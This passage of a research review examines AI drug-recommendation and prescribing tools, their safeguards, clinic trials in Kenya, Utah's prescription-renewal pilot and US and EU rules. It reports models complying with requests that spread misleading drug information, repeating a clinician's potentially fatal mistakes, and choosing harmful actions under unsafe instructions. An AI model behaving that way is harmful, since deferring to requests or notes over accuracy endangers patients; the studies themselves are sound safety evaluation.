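In SEMPA, the drafter-and-critic system by Jiang and colleagues, both copies of the language model can look up entries in DrugBank, a drug database. One of the patients resembles Mrs Hale: 71 years old, with heart failure, diabetes, an irregular heartbeat and moderately reduced kidney function. The first draft listed 22 drugs, including metformin and ketorolac, a painkiller that can damage weak kidneys. The critic flagged both, and the next draft replaced them with insulin and paracetamol. After five rounds the list had nine drugs, seven of which the doctors had also ordered.

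The researchers chose that example, so the experiments that remove one part at a time are better evidence. Without the critic, Jaccard similarity fell from 0.312 to 0.187, and the DDI rate fell from 1.7% to zero. The first model then prescribed only a short, cautious list that left some of the patients' illnesses untreated. Much of the critic's benefit therefore came from making prescriptions more complete.

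A final stage removes contraindicated drugs and limits interactions, but omitting this stage raised the drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate only from 1.7% to 1.8%. The limit was probably too loose to matter. It caps the severity-weighted interaction rate at 0.5 and counts a moderate interaction as 0.4, so a list in which every pair of drugs interacted moderately would pass.

Jiang and colleagues also checked the prescriptions against the Beers and STOPP criteria, expert lists of drugs that older people should usually avoid. SEMPA broke the Beers criteria 61% less often than RETAIN, a neural network from 2016, and STOPP 58% less often. Its drug lists were about a fifth shorter, which explains only part of the difference. These results are better evidence of safety than the DDI rate, because SEMPA did not use these criteria as rules.

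The quality scores are weaker evidence because two language models gave them, and one of those models, GLM-5, also wrote SEMPA's prescriptions. On a five-point safety scale, GLM-5 scored SEMPA 0.89 points higher than the best older system, while GPT-4o scored it 0.50 points higher. Part of GLM-5's larger margin may come from bias toward its own output.

A critic can fail to catch missing drugs. SEMPA's worst cases were the 23 patients whose medication lists from the system overlapped least with their doctors' lists. In eight, the critic had warned about the kidneys or liver, and the drafting model dropped a whole class of drugs when a lower dose would have been enough. The critic did not object because a list without those drugs received the maximum safety score. In nine others, the disease was rare and the system missed the specific drug for it. In the remaining six, the two copies of the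 model disagreed over conflicting guidelines until they reached the round limit.

Two copies of one model probably also share gaps in their knowledge. Splitting the check into narrow steps, each with its own data, reduces that problem. *Rx Strategist* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used separate stages to check a prescription's indication, dose and interactions against a database of active ingredients, and reported results comparable to those of a very experienced clinical pharmacist. Those checks would not detect that Mrs Hale's heparin was missing, because they start from the drugs already on the prescription. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) finds only limited evidence that systems of this general kind improve medication safety in practice.

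### Withholding uncertain answers

A system can also decline to answer, or abstain, when its confidence is low, and pass the patient to a person. This helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the error is 0.20. *HADRec* (2026), a drug recommender, reports calibration errors of 0.09 on MIMIC-III and 0.04 on MIMIC-IV and describes its probabilities as trustworthy.

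A low calibration error is easy to achieve on this task, though. Suppose doctors order 20 of 131 drug classes for the average patient. A program that gave every class a score of 15% for every patient would be almost perfectly calibrated, even though it would score heparin and metformin the same. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the score and what happened (1 if the doctor ordered the drug, 0 if not), so lower is better. This program would get 0.13, and *HADRec* gets 0.12 on MIMIC-III. The comparison is rough because *HADRec*'s drug list may be a different length, but its scores may be much less informative than its calibration error suggests.

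*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that two open language models were strongly overconfident when answering exam questions. Adjusting a single number that softens all the probabilities removed most of the calibration error. Even after this adjustment, withholding the least confident answers helped substantially only for the more accurate model, which needed it less.

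A model's stated confidence can also be badly wrong. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested eight models on questions about over-the-counter medicines. In one example, a model answered that the person could take more, with a confidence of nine out of ten, when the correct answer was no. A safeguard that withholds low-confidence answers would have let this one through.

Letting the model abstain may not help either. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B answered 47.8% of medical questions correctly when it had to answer. When allowed to abstain, it did so on 22.2% of questions, and its accuracy fell to 37.2%. If the study counts abstentions as wrong, which seems likely, the model was right on about 48% of the questions it did answer, so it was about as likely to withhold a correct answer as a wrong one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that instructions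 to abstain also fail when a small model is given misleading text. That study used general questions, but a health record that still lists a stopped drug is misleading in the same way.

Gu and colleagues set the model's score cutoff using patients it was not trained on, rather than relying on the model's own judgement of its confidence. They choose a cutoff that keeps the average mismatch between the recommended drugs and those the doctors prescribed below a target, then apply the same cutoff to new patients. This limit holds only on average, and only if new patients resemble those used to set the cutoff, so it guarantees nothing for an individual patient such as Mrs Hale and may fail at another hospital. The method also cannot abstain, and it meets a stricter target by recommending more drugs.

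### Reminding the model to be careful

The simplest safeguard is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. In a study led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, researchers gave 20 open models instructions that conflicted with patient safety and asked them to choose among harmful and safe actions. With short reminders that encouraged the models to verify the request or refer it to someone else, harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*).

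About six in ten of the harmful choices remained. The study collected more than 10 million answers from only 601 cases, of which 501 were variants of 50 templates and 100 came from MIMIC-IV, so most of the answers are repeats under different conditions. When asked the same question ten times, the models gave the same type of answer every time in 80.4% of cases. In some of the other cases they switched between safe and harmful answers, so a hospital that tested a prompt once could easily miss the harmful one.

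An earlier Mount Sinai study tested six models on 300 cases that contained an invented disease, test result or symptom. Without safeguards, the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in up to 83% of cases (Medical Economics, 2025). A one-line caution nearly halved these errors, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Making the models' word choices less random did not help.

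In both studies the danger was in the request, so a model reminded to check could find it there. A reminder probably helps less with Mrs Hale's metformin, because nobody has asked for anything improper and the danger lies in a laboratory result. In RxEval, repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt worked well, perhaps because it pointed the model to the specific fact.

### Missing facts and failures of judgement

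A model can have the right fact and still give bad advice. Mass General Brigham's *large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a test in which five models from OpenAI and Meta always matched brand-name drugs with their generic names correctly. Researchers then made 50 requests such as asking for a note telling people that Tylenol had new side effects and that they should take acetaminophen, which is the same drug, instead. The models overwhelmingly complied. Retrieval could not have prevented this, because the models already had the fact it would have supplied.

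Most failures in the NHS study were also not factual. Retrieval would have prevented the brand-name errors. A rule in code could have caught the advice to stop certain drugs abruptly, because a list of drugs that need gradual reduction is easy to write. A critic or a reminder might have prompted the model to check why a patient was taking verapamil before advising her to stop, though nobody has tested either on these patients.

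For the frail woman of 80 who had stopped her heart drugs, retrieval and rules could make the recommendation worse. Guidelines recommend those drugs for her conditions, so a system that looked up the guidelines would find more support for restarting all four. Recognising that the guidelines no longer suit her requires a judgement about her remaining life and what she wants from treatment, which none of the safeguards above provides.

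The case of the woman with type 1 diabetes and missing insulin is a different problem, because the safe response was to ask her about it. *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026) includes a benchmark that tests the ability to ask. It hides facts that could change the decision and lets the system ask a limited number of questions to find them before making a recommendation. A tool that only reads the record cannot ask the patient, so it has to leave the question to the clinician who receives its advice.

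## What happens when such tools are used in clinics?

Clinicians may follow, adapt or ignore a model's advice, so the model's accuracy alone doesn't determine what happens to the patient. If a tool catches 80 of every 100 prescribing errors and clinicians act on a quarter of its warnings, it prevents 20 errors. A better model that catches 95 would prevent only about 24, whereas persuading clinicians to act on half of the first tool's warnings would prevent 40. The tool will also give some harmful advice, and clinicians may follow that too.

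In clinics, researchers have most closely studied tools that comment on a clinician's plan, and the tools in Utah's pilots mostly renew existing prescriptions. Neither kind proposes a whole drug list from a longitudinal record, as LAMO and FLAME do, so their results are only indirect evidence about those two systems.

### Which advice clinicians followed

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about four years and prescribe without a doctor. In 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult to its record system. Pressing it sent the notes from that visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. From July to September, clinicians used the button in 47% of consultations.

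In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of those visits across 16 clinics.

| What the physicians found | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's first notes raised a safety concern | 547 | 37.2% |
| AI Consult gave harmful advice | 115 | 7.8% |
| The harmful advice reached the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
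| AI Consult led the clinician to remove or reduce a risk | 118 | 8.0% |
| The clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful advice | 362 | 24.6% |

Unsuitable drugs were the most common problem in both the clinicians' notes and the harmful advice. The paper's abstract describes the risk as fully removed in all 118 visits, but its results show that clinicians removed it in 67 and only reduced it in 51.

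By this count, clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the helpful advice. Much of this gap could arise because clinicians often left their plans unchanged, as they did in 62% of visits. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that in most of them the model had failed to object to something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas following helpful advice usually meant rewriting a plan.

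Follow-up found no patients injured by the advice. However, the study had no comparison group and only 14 of the patients were 60 or older, so it provides little evidence about people like Mrs Hale, who have several diseases and take many drugs.

### Advice that repeats the clinician's mistake

A model that endorses a wrong treatment may be following the clinician who wrote the notes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 61 published hospital cases with eight models in 21 configurations, which differed partly in how long the model reasoned. Each model read the case alone, then again with a list of possible diagnoses and next steps from either an expert or an imaginary inexperienced clinician who had missed the diagnosis. The instructions told the model to do its own analysis whichever list it received.

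The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20 percentage points on average. Some of that gain came from models repeating the correct diagnosis from the list. The misleading list lowered the share by 5 points on average and by 30 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro's share barely changed.

The misleading list also contained harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps graded potentially fatal, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. These figures probably overstate the list's influence, since a model might have proposed some of the same steps without seeing it. The cases are also rare and difficult, and the test covered diagnoses and next steps, not drug lists.

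Still, the result matters for AI Consult, which used the model most affected by the misleading list. It also matters for Mrs Hale, because if the admitting doctor's plan says "continue home medicines", a model reviewing that plan may be more likely to overlook her metformin than one given only her kidney results.

Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies. In the three models they tried, telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy it had lost to misleading notes. They also ran each model 20 times on the same case and kept only the advice that appeared in more than half the runs, which cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. This filter requires many more runs and could also discard a correct warning that the model gives only some of the time.

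### Fewer errors on paper

Penda rebuilt AI Consult in early 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The new version runs whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge the red pop-up but still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

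Clinicians with the tool made 12.7% fewer treatment errors (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%) and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The paper also reports one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. The starting rate is high because "treatment" here includes referrals, follow-up and what clinicians told patients, as well as drugs. Wrong prescriptions were also less common among clinicians with the tool.

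The tool had a much smaller effect in its first month, when treatment errors were 4.3% lower with it, a difference that could be chance. Clinicians with the tool also left serious warnings unresolved almost as often as the model would have flagged in the notes of clinicians without it. Penda then had respected colleagues at each clinic coach the others, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved serious warnings compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% of visits, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the tool. The model was GPT-4o throughout, but Penda had also made the software faster, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

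The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. A tool that prompts clinicians to fill in missing details will make their notes look better whether or not patients get better care, and history-taking errors fell the most, by 32%. The physicians also agreed only weakly with each other about which visits contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

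The effect on patients was less clear. When Penda phoned them eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data.

### Did patients do better?

A randomized trial can answer questions that past records cannot, because chance decides which patients see a clinician with the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran at Penda from April to July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which still ran on GPT-4o.

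The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm such as a wrong prescription or a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the clinician was in.

In the trial, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher).

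The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If patients at some clinics were sicker, a comparison within each clinic is fairer. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that is the adjusted figure.

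The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only comments on a plan. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. According to WNYC, detecting a difference would take about 139,000 patients.

The notes improved again. In 2,000 visits that the physicians reviewed, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. Prescribing changed less. Clinicians treated fever correctly, including by withholding antibiotics, in 42% of the cases reviewed with the tool and 46% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. The trial weakens the case that better notes lead to better outcomes, though it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

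#### What the trial says about safety

Six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital during the trial, and the reviewers traced none of these events to the tool. The abstract concludes that the assistance "was safe", but the discussion states that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm and that finding no difference between the groups does not establish equal safety. The more cautious reading is correct, because only 136 of the patients were over 55 and the two-week follow-up was too short for most harm from long-term drugs to appear.

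The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, followed 57.3% partly and rejected the rest. The reviewing physicians thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Most of the lost benefit in these visits therefore probably came from how clinicians responded to the alerts, which a better model would not fix by itself.

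### A pharmacist working with a model

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a model as an aid for hospital pharmacists in Singapore, who review prescriptions before patients take the drugs. The patients were 40 prepared cases covering 16 specialties, although the paper calls its design prospective. The researchers had placed 91 prescribing errors in the cases, which averaged about 13 drug orders per patient. Six pharmacists reviewed cases with and without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

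Pharmacists found 46% of the errors on their own and 61% with Claude. Claude alone found about half. For errors that could cause serious harm, pharmacists found 66% with Claude, and Claude alone found 52%. Pharmacists alone found about 44% of these, calculated from the paper's report that they found one and a half times as many with Claude.

The difference among the three arrangements was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). With only six pharmacists, four of them fairly junior, the study could have missed a real difference or shown one that arose by chance. The pattern is plausible because a person and a model tend to overlook different things, but a larger study would need to test it.

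Pharmacists caught fewer dosing errors with the model, however, at 43% compared with 52% alone, and dosing errors were among the most common in the cases. Ong and colleagues point out that the model had no curated, up-to-date dosing guidelines. A pharmacist may also check a dose less carefully when the model has not flagged it. In Mrs Hale's case, the pharmacist could miss a preventive dose of heparin prescribed for an existing clot.

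### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

In January 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), a state agency that can suspend some rules for experiments, signed a 12-month agreement with the startup Doctronic. Doctronic's software chats with patients and renews their prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It isn't allowed to start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

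Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Like the scores on recorded prescriptions, this figure measures how closely the system imitates physicians. At that rate, its plan would differ from the physician's for 1,000 of every 100,000 patients.

Utah's pilot of Doctronic's software has three phases. In the first, a licensed clinician must authorise every prescription renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the pilot was still in this phase after about three months, with no serious safety incidents reported. Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk from disagreements between the software and clinicians as minor-to-moderate or lower. The Office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The lack of reported serious incidents is reassuring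 about the software when a clinician checks it, but is little evidence of how safe it would be without one.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

#### Renewing a drug without the full record

One of the main criticisms of the software is that it relies on Surescripts, a network that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, and does not have to read the patient's health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what this can leave out, including kidney results (with metformin as an example), allergies, and hospital notes that show a doctor has stopped a drug. If Mrs Hale asked for more metformin after her third hospital stay, the pharmacy record might still show an active prescription. Whether anyone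 caught the danger would depend on what the software asked her and how well she could answer.

The Office considered making access to the record, or a free video appointment, a condition of renewal, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to agree to one of them and record the reason when they refuse. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. According to the memorandum, pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions without a full record, and missed medicines also cause harm.

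The memorandum also argues that the drugs for which a full record matters most are already excluded, because the list of about 190 drugs omits those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This argument is weaker, since the memorandum itself proposes blood tests or physician visits for several drugs on the list.

| Drug | Condition the Office proposed |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
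| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Questions about bleeding before every refill; a physician visit with a kidney check at about day 90, then a review twice a year |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

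These conditions are sensible, and they suggest that the original list was too generous. The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed that neither clause should apply to the renewals.

Three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, now have pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Nolla's software goes beyond renewing prescriptions and chooses acne treatments. It may choose only from a fixed list of drugs applied to the skin, and it refers uncertain cases to physicians (Mesko, 2026, *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*). August AI's software renews prescriptions and is meant to detect patients who need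 a human decision. The Utah Department of Commerce stresses on its page about the Legion pilot that an agreement is not an endorsement.

### What the rules ask for

US law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, exempt software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
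- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they validated it. Exempt software needs no FDA review before sale, so its maker does not have to show the agency that it benefits patients. The revision relaxed the FDA's treatment of software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

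The last condition is the hardest for medication models to meet. LAMO gives no reasons, so a doctor couldn't review the basis of its drug list. *RES-MR* gives reasons, but they may not be the real basis for its drug choices.

Software outside the exemption is a device, and the evidence the FDA requires depends on the risk. Makers of many devices have to show that their product is as safe and effective as one already on the market, while the riskiest devices normally need clinical studies. Software that renews prescriptions with no clinician involved would not meet the exemption's third condition. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

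Under the European Union's AI Act, makers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in health care, must assess and reduce risks, control the quality of their data, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight, test for accuracy and security, and keep monitoring the system after sale. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A prescribing tool that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

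A company could meet most of the AI Act's duties without showing that patients do better, because the Act mainly governs how a system is built and supervised. The EU's medical device rules, which already apply, address patient benefit more directly. They require a clinical evaluation, and an outside body generally has to approve software that informs treatment decisions. In Kenya, the regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its authority, so the trial there had approval from ethics committees and local authorities but no device review.

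### What researchers want tested first

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind NOHARM, give guidelines for evaluating language models that recommend treatment to patients with several chronic diseases. They drew on earlier studies and on their own tests with clinical data and detailed case studies. They mainly warn that a system can score well on numerical measures and still have serious safety problems that evaluators find only by examining its advice closely. They therefore recommend that researchers use both numerical measures and close examination, design measures around patients with several diseases, and consider whether a free public dataset suits the purpose.

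A clinician should therefore read the whole recommendation for Mrs Hale before anyone relies on its score. The problem occurred in the NHS study, where the model flagged every patient who needed help but gave fully correct advice for only a third of them.

Most published research has not tested what happens when these tools are used in clinics. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 247 studies by what they measured. Of these, 143 measured accuracy, while only 20 dealt with managing high-risk uses, two with privacy and none with security. The review's search ended in January 2025, so it misses the recent work on harm, including NOHARM and the Kenyan trial.

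Mesko, a physician who writes about medical technology, argues that prospective studies should count prescribing errors, interactions, contraindications and adverse events in different groups of patients before any system prescribes without supervision. Mesko also wants monitoring to continue whenever a developer updates the model, which is difficult when research is slow. The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and appeared a year later, after several newer models had replaced it. Its finding about how often clinicians ignore warnings may well apply to newer models, but its count of unsafe alerts applies only to the version it tested.
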